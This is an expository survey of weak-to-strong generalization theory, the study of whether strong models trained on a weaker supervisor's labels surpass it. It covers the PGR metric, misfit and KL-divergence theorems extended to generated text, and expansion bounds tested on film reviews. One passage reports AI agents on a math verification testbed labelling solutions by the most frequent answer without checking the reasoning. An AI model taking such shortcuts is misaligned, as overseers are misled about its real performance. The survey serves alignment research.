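# Weak-to-strong theory on reasoning, text generation and preference tasks

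## The weak-to-strong experiment and what changes when the output is text

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine learning model trained on a less capable model's answers becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Researchers study it mainly because of a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate or compare outputs, then training the models to produce more of the kind rated highly. This works while people can tell a good output from a bad one. Once models write programs or proofs that their raters cannot follow, some ratings will be wrong in ways the raters do not notice. It then matters a great deal whether a model trained on those ratings copies the mistakes or avoids them.

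Researchers can simulate that situation with two models, using the smaller one in place of the human. Such experiments have often had positive results, and theorists have proved theorems about when to expect them. Most of the best-known theorems concern regression or classification, where every input has one correct number or one correct class from a fixed set. Language models mostly produce text, and a mathematics problem or a request for advice has no fixed set of possible answers. It is unsettled how much of the theory still applies to text, partly because researchers give the models quite different tasks in experiments that look similar.

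### Three models and one ratio

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI devised the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It uses a dataset with known correct answers and three models. The *weak supervisor* is a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune (train further, for one task) on correct labels for half of the data. It then labels the other half, and its predictions, including the wrong ones, are the *pseudolabels*. The *strong student* is a much larger pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune only on the pseudolabels. Doing this without trying to filter or repair the pseudolabels is *weak training*. The *strong ceiling* is the same large pretrained model fine-tuned on correct labels instead. It is used only for measurement, because it could not be trained if humans really could not supply correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*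 (2025) still describes the same three steps.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor solves 50% of a set of test problems, the student 62% after weak training, and the ceiling 70%. The student gains 12 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor and 1 if it matched the ceiling.

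PGR is negative when weak training leaves the student below its supervisor. It can also exceed 1, because the ceiling is the result of one particular way of training, not the best the model could do. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a student with a weak teacher outscored the reference model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, on AMC competition problems. When the supervisor and ceiling are close together, small differences in the student's score change PGR a lot. In one text-classification experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the gap was 4 points, and a student that scored 1.1 points below its supervisor had a PGR of −0.29.

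Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Their language tasks came from 22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, all converted to yes-or-no tasks. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, labeled 1 if correct and 0 if not. They replaced the layer that a language model uses to pick its next word with a two-output classifier, so no model generated text in the main language experiments. A pseudolabel was a probability for each class, and guessing would have scored 50%.

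On these tasks, students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. PGR stayed above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors paired with far larger students, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. Adding an *auxiliary confidence loss*, a training term that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the pseudolabels, raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Reward models, which score responses, did far worse when trained by weak supervisors, with a PGR of roughly 0.1. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

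The confidence loss, which produced the founding paper's best result on language tasks, has no obvious counterpart for text. It converts the student's probabilities into hard labels of 0 or 1, using a threshold that puts half of each training batch on either side. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this balancing step is practical only with a small number of classes, and a written solution has no classes to balance. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) argue more broadly that the method does not carry over naturally to open-ended generation, including mathematical reasoning.

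### The student before any training

PGR doesn't account for what the strong model could do before training. Suppose that in the example with 50%, 62% and 70%, the strong model already solves 60% with a good prompt and no training. Then 10 of the 12 points between student and supervisor were there at the start, and the pseudolabels added 2. Measuring from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's gives a ratio of (62 − 60)/(70 − 60) = 0.2.

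The figures 0.6 and 0.2 are consistent because 0.6 measures how far the student ended up above its supervisor, while 0.2 measures how much the training contributed. The 0.2 is more relevant to a theory meant to explain why learning from flawed labels works, but computing it requires a fourth measurement.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied a related question, whether a model trained on correctly labelled easy problems can then solve hard ones. Their score, the "Supervision Gap Recovered", sets zero at the untrained model's performance when prompted without examples. They chose this over a weak-model baseline because the untrained strong model greatly outperformed a trained weak one in their experiments. When that happens, a student can have a substantial PGR, which is measured from the weak model, even if it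 learned nothing or got worse.

Even in classification experiments, a pretrained model can sometimes do the task well without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also tried prompting on seven of their language tasks. It did badly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with full fine-tuning on many tasks. The problem is harder to avoid with reasoning and free text, because a pretrained language model already writes solutions and replies of some quality. A fair part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from the model learning to work step by step and put the answer where the grader expects it.

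A case from Yang and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with Gemma-2b as the supervisor and Llama2-70b as the student, both small by present standards. The supervisor solved 25.2% of the test problems, and the student solved 29.0% after weak training on all of the supervisor's solutions. The reported PGR of 0.083 implies a ceiling of about 72%. With no training at all, the same student solved 56.5% when given four of the supervisor's solutions as examples in its prompt, which would correspond to a PGR of 0.67. Weak training therefore left the student about 27 points below what it could do with a few examples.

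But the untrained student's score depends on the prompt. Without examples, the same Llama2-70b solved 12.4% of the problems, or 18.4% when told to think step by step, and weak training looks like a solid gain over either figure. The four-example prompt also includes some weak supervision, since the examples came from the supervisor. However, the researchers drew them at random, and the supervisor is right about a quarter of the time, so about one of the four solutions would be correct. The examples probably conveyed a format rather than taught any mathematics.

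The fourth measurement, the student's standalone performance, can also make a result look better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after training under a supervisor with 70%. Prior ability alone does not explain this result, because the student began below its supervisor and finished above it. The paper's proposed explanation is complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models are right about different things. A table that lists only the supervisor, trained student and ceiling does not distinguish this case from one in which the student already scored 74% before training. Some recent work includes the extra measurement. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* plots the standalone student next to the trained one, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*,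 run a baseline with a heavily optimized prompt.

### Writing an answer and judging one

Two experiments can use the same mathematics problems and still set different tasks. In one problem that Yang and colleagues print, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many, so John has 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. Their weak model left out the doubling and answered 10 + 5 = 15.

In the *production* form, a model receives the question and writes a solution. In a *verification task*, it receives the question and a finished solution, such as the one that ends in 15, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". Verification is binary classification on any subject, so the classification theorems apply to it unchanged.

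Much of what those theorems rely on is missing in the production form. When the supervisor's verdict on a solution is wrong, the right verdict is the other one, but when its answer of 15 is wrong, the right answer could be any other number. There can also be more than one correct output. A student may double 10 and add 5, or it may introduce an unknown *x* for Bob's roommates and substitute at the end, and these two correct texts share few sentences. In classification, agreement between student and supervisor is a count of matching labels, but here it depends on whether one compares the wording, the steps or the final number. Guessing also scores 50% on a balanced verification task but, as Hase and colleagues note, 0% on GSM8K.

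A *preference* task lies in between. The model picks the better of two solutions. This is again a choice between two options, but the label describes how the solutions compare, not either one on its own. One solution can be better than the other even when both are wrong.

Wen and colleagues let AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods on three testbeds: chat preference, math verification and coding verification. All three are binary classification tasks. On chat preference, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers tuned by hand. That is a high score for choosing between two responses, but it is not evidence about writing one. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on a production model, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The verification format also allowed shortcuts. On the math testbed, the agents found that the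 most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could label solutions without checking the reasoning.

### Chess puzzles, the early exception

One task in the founding paper required the model to write text instead of choosing between classes, a chess experiment that Burns and colleagues call "a generative task". They gave the model the moves of a game up to the puzzle position, as text, and had it write the next move, for example "Qxc1+" (queen takes on c1 with check). They used the supervisor's single most likely move as the pseudolabel and counted a student's move as correct only if it matched the best move.

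Because the model names a move, the task belongs with production, though it is a simple case. The output is a few characters long, a typical position allows a few dozen legal moves, and the grader accepts one of them. One could rewrite the task as classification, with the legal moves in each position as the classes, which nobody could do for a page of algebra.

The results differed from those on the yes-or-no language tasks. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and rose above 0.4 only when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it had risen on the language tasks. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no training beyond pretraining, which had included many chess games.

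This comparison is limited evidence of a problem with generated output, because the chess and language setups differed in several ways. The chess students trained for five passes over the data, compared with two for the language tasks, without early stopping, and on single moves instead of probabilities. Any of these differences could lead a student to copy errors. Burns and colleagues left more complicated generative tasks to future work.

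### Four kinds of label

In that later work, "label" can mean four things, which differ in what the supervisor does, what the student learns to do, and what counts as a wrong label.

| Label | Supervisor's task | Student's task | A wrong label is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | write a solution | write a solution | a solution with a false answer or a faulty step |
| Reward on the student's own attempt | score what the student wrote | write a solution | a high score for a bad attempt, or a low one for a good attempt |
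| Preference between two responses | pick the better response | score responses so that the better one comes out ahead | a pick that goes against the reference judgement |
| Whole free response | write a reply | write a reply | hard to define, since many replies are acceptable |

With rewards, the supervisor judges text and the student writes it, so a theorem that compares their functions input by input cannot be applied until someone defines a common output. With free responses, both models do the same job, but there is no answer key, so a judge's opinion replaces accuracy in the PGR formula.

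The theorems rest on several kinds of assumptions. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), for instance, ties the student's gain to its misfit, the disagreement with the supervisor that remains after weak training. Other results need expansion, which means roughly that wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Three questions apply to each assumption for each kind of label: whether it can be stated for the task without a fixed set of classes, whether it can be tested with the models and data of a real experiment, and whether the experiments supported it.

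## Misfit: from class probabilities to whole sequences

Misfit is the disagreement between student and supervisor that remains after weak training, even though that training rewards agreement. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so a larger misfit means a larger guaranteed gain. The theorem applies to predicting numbers. Later work extended it to class probabilities, and formally it extends to whole texts as well. But its conditions are much harder to meet for texts, and the gain it guarantees may be unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

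### The projection argument

The theorem treats each model as a function from inputs to numbers, and the distance between two functions is the average squared difference between their outputs. The student's internal representation of the input is fixed after pretraining, and weak training only fits a function, usually a linear one, on top of it. The functions the student can learn this way form a set *S*. Ideal weak training produces the member of *S* closest to the supervisor, which is the supervisor's projection onto *S*.

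Suppose there are only two inputs, the correct output for both is 0, and the supervisor predicts 3 and 4. Suppose also that the student can output any number on the first input but always outputs 0 on the second. The closest it can get to the supervisor is 3 and 0, so it repeats the supervisor's error on the first input but not on the second. The supervisor's squared errors add up to 25 and the student's to 9. The difference, 16, equals the squared disagreement between them.

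In general, write *w* for the supervisor, *s* for the student after weak training and *g* for the true target. The theorem assumes that *g* is in *S* (realizability) and that *S* is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in *S* is also in *S*. A small step from *s* towards *g* therefore stays inside *S*. Since *s* is already the closest member to *w*, the step can't reduce the distance to *w*, so for every *t* between 0 and 1

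$$2t\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-w)] + t^2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)^2] \ge 0.$$

Dividing by *t* and letting it shrink to zero leaves $\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-w)] \ge 0$. The supervisor's error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(g-w)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g-s)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-w)],$$

and because the last term is not negative,

$$\mathbb{E}[(g-s)^2] \le \mathbb{E}[(g-w)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2].$$

The proof assumes nothing about the supervisor. However, if the supervisor already lies in *S*, the student copies it exactly, so the misfit is 0 and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. If *S* contains every linear function of the representation, steps away from *g* are allowed too, and the inequality becomes an equality. This is probably why the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit in the paper's experiments on synthetic data.

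A second version of the theorem allows the best function in *S* to miss the target by a small squared distance ε, and the student to see only *n* examples. The inequality then holds up to terms of order √ε and $n^{-1/4}$. Those terms were not always small. On ESOL, a dataset of molecular properties, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89 for one pair of models, although squared error cannot be negative and the student's actual error was 1.39. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also has experiments on text, but the models still output numbers, grading students' essays from 1 to 5 or rating French reviews from 0 to 4.

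### From squared error to probabilities

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, observed that the geometry works for a whole family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each is built from a strictly convex function ψ:

$$D_\psi(p,q) = \psi(p) - \psi(q) - \langle p - q, \nabla\psi(q)\rangle.$$

This is the amount by which a straight-line approximation of ψ at *q* falls short of ψ at *p*. Squared distance is one member of the family. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, is another:

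$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is an average over outputs *y* drawn from the first distribution, so swapping the arguments changes the result. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

For KL the projection argument is short. Let the student *s* minimize KL(*s*‖*w*) over a convex set of distributions that contains the target *g*. A small step towards *g* can't lower this quantity, so its derivative in that direction is at least zero:

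$$\sum_y \big(g(y)-s(y)\big)\ln\frac{s(y)}{w(y)} \ge 0.$$

The part of the sum weighted by *s* is the misfit, KL(*s*‖*w*). The part weighted by *g* equals KL(*g*‖*w*) − KL(*g*‖*s*), which is how much closer the student is to the target than the supervisor is. So, averaging over inputs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s) \le \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,w) - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w).$$

Adding the entropy of *g* (its own built-in uncertainty) to both sides turns the two errors into cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

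Realizability now means that some setting of the student reproduces the true class probabilities exactly. Convexity means that averaging the probabilities of two possible students gives a third possible student. An ordinary classification layer isn't convex in this sense, because it computes a linear score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, and an average of two such outputs is generally not the output of any single layer. To fix this, Mulgund and Pabbaraju train *k* layers at once and use a weighted average of their outputs. With *c* classes, the inequality then holds up to an error of order √(*c*/*k*), as long as no layer gives any class a probability too close to zero.

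The remaining premise is that the student is the first argument of the training objective, as in the reverse KL, KL(*s*‖*w*). Standard training puts the supervisor first, as in the forward KL, KL(*w*‖*s*).

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this recipe on four text-classification datasets, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and three larger GPT-2 models as students. They kept the pretrained representations frozen and averaged 100 layers. Every student had a lower loss than its supervisor, and larger students had both a higher misfit and a lower loss. Under the inequality, the gain should have been at least the misfit, apart from the error term, but it was consistently smaller.

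They attribute much of this to realizability, since the strong models kept a substantial test loss even when trained on correct labels. When they replaced the ground truth with the predictions of the strong ceiling, gain and misfit matched more closely. This substitution makes realizability true by construction, but the gain then measures progress towards the ceiling, much as in PGR, rather than towards the truth.

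### Treating every text as a class

The KL inequality does not depend on the number of classes, as long as that number is finite. A language model writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100 per reply, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies. Each reply can count as a class, and its probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The inequality then applies unchanged to worked solutions and free responses. The assumption can therefore be stated for text, but whether the premises are ever true is a harder question.

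The failure of convexity is easy to miss because there are two natural ways to average language models, and only one gives the average that the theorem needs. Suppose a solution has two lines, each in arithmetic or algebraic style. One student picks arithmetic with probability 0.9 on each line, regardless of what came before, and another picks algebra with probability 0.9 in the same way. Mixing their whole-text distributions means tossing a fair coin once and letting the chosen student write both lines, so 18% of solutions switch style halfway. Averaging their next-line probabilities means weighting the two students equally on every line, so each style always has probability 0.5 and half of the solutions switch.

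A single model that reproduces the whole-text mixture has to weight the two students according to how likely each was to have written the text so far:

$$p(y_h \mid y_{<h}) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i(y_{<h})\, p_i(y_h \mid y_{<h})}{\sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i(y_{<h})},$$

where the λ are the mixing weights, $y_h$ is the next token and $y_{<h}$ is everything before it. The students in the example ignore earlier lines, so no student of that kind can do this. A model with a fixed representation and one trainable softmax layer generally can't do it either. A large network that can change all its weights might approximate many such mixtures, so convexity may fail only mildly in practice, but it is hard to see how anyone would check.

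Convexity is also sufficient but not necessary. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a synthetic regression test in which a nonlinear function after the last layer makes the student's function class non-convex. The gain still tracked the misfit for all three nonlinear functions tried.

The many-layer remedy can be applied to text by training *k* output layers and picking one at random to write the whole reply, but the proof then gives no useful guarantee. In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's proof, the constant in front of √(*c*/*k*) depends on the inverse of the class probabilities, and with *c* classes some of those probabilities must be 1/*c* or smaller. The error term is therefore at least $c^2/(2\sqrt{k})$. With 100 layers, that is 0.2 nats for two classes and 50,000 nats for the 1,000 classes of the image dataset ImageNet. For $10^{470}$ classes, no practical *k* would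 make it small. The experiments did far better than the proof guarantees, but the match between gain and misfit on synthetic data was noisier at 100 classes. On ImageNet, adding layers did not steadily close the gap as it did on the other datasets, which Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect is due to the number of classes.

### Forward and reverse KL for a model that writes

Reversing the direction of the KL divergence between two classifiers requires only a small change to the loss function, because both models assign a probability to every class. In text generation, reversing it also changes which model produces the training texts.

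In ordinary weak training on worked solutions, the supervisor writes the solutions and the student learns to make them more probable. This minimizes the forward KL, which is an average over the supervisor's texts. To minimize the reverse KL, the student must write solutions during training and the supervisor must compute their probabilities, which is closer to methods that train a student on its own attempts. The theorem therefore does not cover the standard experiment on worked solutions.

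The two directions of KL also reward different behaviour. A supervisor might give the right answer in a short wording with probability 0.6, the right answer in a long wording with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. A student that always writes the short right answer has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51 nats. Its forward KL is infinite, because it never writes two of the supervisor's three texts. Forward KL thus pushes the student to make the supervisor's mistakes as often as the supervisor does, while reverse KL lets it drop them. On preference data, where outputs are classes, losses with a reverse term have done better in some experiments.

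But reverse KL has a drawback that matters more for text. A strong student may be able to solve a problem by a method that the supervisor would almost never write. If the supervisor gives that solution a probability of one in a billion, a student that always wrote it would have a reverse KL of ln(10⁹), about 20.7 nats, compared with 0.51 for always writing the short right answer. The objective therefore pushes the student back towards solutions the supervisor is likely to write.

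Both sides of the inequality can still be measured for models that generate text, without summing over $10^{470}$ replies. The gain is the average of ln(*s*/*w*) over reference texts, so it can be measured by scoring a set of reference solutions under both models. The misfit is the average of the same quantity over texts that the student writes. Both measurements require the supervisor's probabilities, which are available from a small model but not from a human rater.

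Realizability is harder to test with texts than with labels. When each input has one correct label, a perfect model has zero loss, so any loss that remains after training on correct labels is some evidence that the model class lacks the target. With texts, even a perfect model has a positive loss because it can't predict which of many acceptable wordings the reference will use, so a high loss on reference solutions may reflect a poor model or just varied writing.

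### A large misfit with no gain in accuracy

The inequality also needs a target distribution. For a yes-or-no question, the correct label determines that distribution, which puts all the probability on one class. But if the answer to a word problem is 25, the answer key doesn't determine how to divide the probability among the many texts that end in 25, and the theorem's guarantee depends on that division.

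Return to the supervisor with probabilities 0.6 (short and right), 0.1 (long and right) and 0.3 (wrong), and compare two students.

| | Short, right | Long, right | Wrong | Misfit KL(*s*‖*w*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | 70% |
| Student that swaps wordings | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 70% |
| Student that corrects errors | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 90% |

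The swapping student's misfit is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.5 ln 6, or about 0.90 nats, and it is right as often as before. The correcting student keeps the 6:1 ratio between the two wordings and moves 20 percentage points of probability from the wrong answer to the right one. Its misfit is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12 nats, which is less than a seventh of the swapping student's, even though only the correcting student has become more accurate.

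This is compatible with the theorem, even when every premise holds. Suppose the target distribution puts 0.1 on the short wording and 0.9 on the long one, and the student's class consists of all mixtures of the swapping student and that target. The class is convex and contains the target, and the swapping student is its closest member to the supervisor in reverse KL. The swapping student's loss falls by 0.8 ln 6, about 1.43 nats, which is well above the misfit. All of that improvement comes from matching the target's higher probability for the long wording. If the target always used the short wording, the same student's loss would rise by ln 6, about 1.79 nats, so the premises could not all be true. The correcting student improves by ln(9/7), about 0.25 nats, against any target that is always right, however it divides probability between the two wordings.

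Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy even in classification, where the gap between loss and accuracy comes mostly from the model's confidence. Generated text can also differ in wording, style and length, and these differences can make up most of the misfit.

When answers are checkable, the misfit on whole texts can be split into the misfit on final answers plus the average misfit on wording given the answer. The answer part is 0 for the swapping student and the whole 0.12 for the correcting student. An experimenter can estimate it by sampling many solutions from each model and counting final answers. This does not work for free responses, which have no final answer to count. Even with checkable answers, a student that minimizes the total misfit does not necessarily minimize the answer part, so the theorem does not carry over to answers alone.

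### What happens as texts get longer

Misfit on a text is a sum over its tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w) = \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<h}\sim s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(s(\cdot\mid y_{<h})\,\|\,w(\cdot\mid y_{<h})\big)\Big].$$

A difference of 0.01 nats per token, which might only reflect a habit of phrasing, adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token solution. Misfits from tasks with different text lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

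Length causes a deeper problem when realizability fails. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees texts from some source and picks a model from a fixed class by next-token prediction, the usual way of training language models. Weak training on worked solutions has this form, with the supervisor as the source, and so does training the strong ceiling, with correct solutions as the source. The error measure is the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole texts, which is at most 2.

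If the class contains the source exactly, the error shrinks as the number of examples grows and does not depend on the length of the texts. If it doesn't, the error can grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues give examples in which the class contains a model within ε² of the source, but next-token prediction selects one whose error is of order ε² times the length, capped at a constant. If the best available model has an error of 0.001, the learned one could have an error of around 0.1 for 100 tokens and around 1 for 1,000, up to a constant factor. Every objective that sums a loss over tokens has the same growth in the worst case, so changing the token-level loss doesn't avoid it. A different estimator avoids it, but requires an optimization that is impractical for real models.

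This is bad for the strong ceiling, because training on even correct solutions may produce a worse model than the class allows. It could help or hurt the student, since failing to match a flawed supervisor is not in itself harmful. The squared-loss theorem tolerates a small failure of realizability with an extra error term of order √ε, but these examples are a reason not to assume the same tolerance for long texts. However, they are worst cases. Next-token prediction avoids the growth when the class is close to the source in χ² divergence, which is a stricter condition, and nobody knows whether large pretrained models meet it.

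### Bounds without convexity

Two other analyses drop the premises that text violates most clearly. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL and the squared Hellinger distance. It shows that the student's error and the supervisor's error differ by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. This result requires neither convexity nor realizability, but it limits change in both directions, so a student with a small misfit can't be much better or much worse than its supervisor.

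A bound of this type is useful for text because a version of it applies directly to accuracy. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most √(KL/2). The event can be "the final answer is right", however many texts that covers. The limit is about 24 percentage points for the correcting student, whose accuracy changed by 20, and about 67 points for the swapping student, whose accuracy did not change. Misfit on whole texts therefore limits how much accuracy can change but does not guarantee any change. The bound stops being informative at 2 nats, where the limit reaches 100 points. A 200-token solution has that much misfit at only 0.01 nats per token.

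Yao and colleagues compared loss functions in their experiments but did not test the bound itself. They used GPT-2 models for binary classification on two datasets about harmless and helpful responses. When they flipped 10% to 40% of the supervisor's labels, the Hellinger loss performed best. They leave open whether any of this works for generative tasks.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, recover an inequality of the original shape without convexity or realizability. Their version is about averages over many training runs, in which both the supervisor and the student vary at random:

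$$\mathbb{E}[\text{student error}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{supervisor error}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{misfit}] + \epsilon.$$

The earlier theorems left ε mostly implicit, but here ε has a formula. It is zero when the student matches its "posterior mean" supervisor, the average of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. For KL, the average is over log-probabilities. The idea is that individual supervisors make idiosyncratic errors, and a student that learns only what the supervisors have in common does not inherit those errors.

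Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in one regression model. As the student becomes much wider than the supervisor, ε approaches zero while the misfit approaches a positive value, which guarantees a gain. A larger student makes the gain more reliable but not larger. They also prove a companion inequality for the forward KL, the direction used in ordinary training. It bounds KL(*s*‖*g*) instead of KL(*g*‖*s*). Because a softmax student gives every text some probability, this error is infinite unless the target does too, even for wrong solutions.

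In their experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, students that learned from the combined predictions of several supervisors had a lower loss than students that learned from one. This fits the theory, but every task was again binary classification. For whole texts, the formula for ε sums the squared differences in log-probability over all possible replies and counts each reply equally. Almost all of the $10^{470}$ replies are gibberish that neither model would write, and they would dominate the sum.

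## Expansion and coverage: what is a neighbour of a mathematics problem?

The misfit theorems describe the set of functions a student can learn. Another branch of the theory concerns how the inputs relate to each other. Suppose a supervisor labels one film review wrongly and a close paraphrase of it correctly. A student that gives both reviews the same label can't agree with the supervisor on both, and if it labels the paraphrase correctly, it corrects the supervisor's error. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) turned this idea into error bounds for classifiers in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and checked the main assumption on real reviews. The idea is harder to apply to mathematics problems, because it is unclear which problems a student should treat alike.

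### Covered inputs, neighbours and expansion

In this theory, every input has one true label. The supervisor gives pseudolabels to some inputs, which are called *covered*, and abstains on the rest, which are called *uncovered*. The student trains only on covered inputs. It can improve on its supervisor by being right on covered inputs that the supervisor got wrong (*pseudolabel correction*) or by being right on uncovered inputs (*coverage expansion*).

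The bounds apply to each true class separately. Within a class, α is the share of covered inputs that the supervisor labels wrongly, and it must be below one half.

Each input also has a set of *neighbours*. The theory allows any symmetric choice, such as paraphrases of a text, or texts with similar embeddings (the numerical representations a model computes). A student is *robust* at an input if it gives all the neighbours the same label as the input. A neighbour with a different true label harms the argument, because a student that labels both inputs correctly is then not robust. Lang and colleagues also prove versions of their theorems for students that agree on most neighbours instead of all, but these versions require a stricter form of expansion.

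Expansion says that right and wrong pseudolabels sit close together. Let *B* be the correctly labelled inputs of a class and *A* the wrongly labelled ones. The pair satisfies (*c*, *q*)-expansion if every set *U* of correctly labelled inputs that makes up more than a share *q* of *B* has enough neighbours in *A*:

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U)\mid A) > c\,P(U\mid B).$$

Suppose the supervisor labels 89 of 100 negative reviews correctly and 11 wrongly, and *c* is 0.8. Any half of the 89 must then have neighbours among more than 40% of the 11, which means at least five of them. The theorem needs this to hold only for sets on which some possible student is both right and robust, which is why researchers can try to measure it.

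### The bound, term by term

Let *d* be the share of covered inputs on which student and supervisor disagree, and let *r* be the share on which the student corrects the supervisor. The student keeps α − *r* of the supervisor's errors. It also makes new errors on correctly labelled inputs, but no more than *d* − *r* of them, since the corrections are disagreements too. So

$$\text{student error} \le d + \alpha - 2r.$$

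Without any information about *r*, this only gives *d* + α, which allows the student to be worse than its supervisor. Expansion supplies a minimum for *r*. The theorem requires *d* to be small enough that the student is right and robust on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled inputs. Those inputs have neighbours among at least ¾*c* of the wrongly labelled ones, and a robust student gives these neighbours the same, correct label. Hence *r* is at least ¾*c*α. The published bound also has a penalty for ρ, the share of inputs at which the student is not robust:

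$$\text{student error} \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho + d + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

If ρ is 0 and the student disagrees with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is wrong, the bound guarantees a gain once *c* exceeds 2/3.

Disagreement with the teacher weakens the student's guarantee here, whereas the misfit theorems subtract it from the error. The two results are compatible because the misfit theorems assume convexity and realizability, which ensure that disagreement moves the student towards the truth. Expansion guarantees only a minimum amount of useful disagreement, and any disagreement beyond that might be new errors.

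### The check on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb reviews with a deliberately crude supervisor. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. It covers only 6% of the reviews. The student is a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model.

To measure expansion, the researchers generated a correctly labelled neighbour for each wrongly labelled review. For example, the supervisor gives a positive pseudolabel to a negative review that calls a film "an incredible burden". A paraphrase model removes the misleading "incredible" and GPT-4 adds "horrible", so that the supervisor labels the new text correctly. The researchers then trained a student and compared the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose neighbour it got right with the share of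 correctly labelled reviews it got right. The ratio of the two shares estimates *c*. They did this for five students trained on different subsets and kept the lowest ratio.

| | Negative reviews (label 0) | Positive reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion *c* | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Disagreement *d* | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
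| Student error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The bound is below the supervisor's error for negative reviews and above it for positive ones, and the student's actual error follows the same pattern. These bound values come from a tighter version of the theorem in the paper's appendix:

$$\text{student error} \le \frac{d-\alpha(2c'-1)+2c'\alpha\rho}{1-2c'\alpha}, \qquad c'=\frac{c}{1-\alpha+c\alpha}.$$

The simpler bound would give 0.09 and 0.37, so the conclusion would be the same.

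With two classes, the relation between *d*, α and *r* is exact, so we can calculate how many of the supervisor's errors the student corrected and how many new ones it made. On negative reviews, the student corrected roughly 86% of the supervisor's errors and made few new ones. On positive reviews, it corrected about 41%, but its new errors slightly outnumbered the corrections. These figures are rough because the disagreement and error rates are each the worst of five runs. Averaged over the runs, the student was slightly more accurate than the supervisor on the covered positive reviews (69.1% against 67.1%), but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

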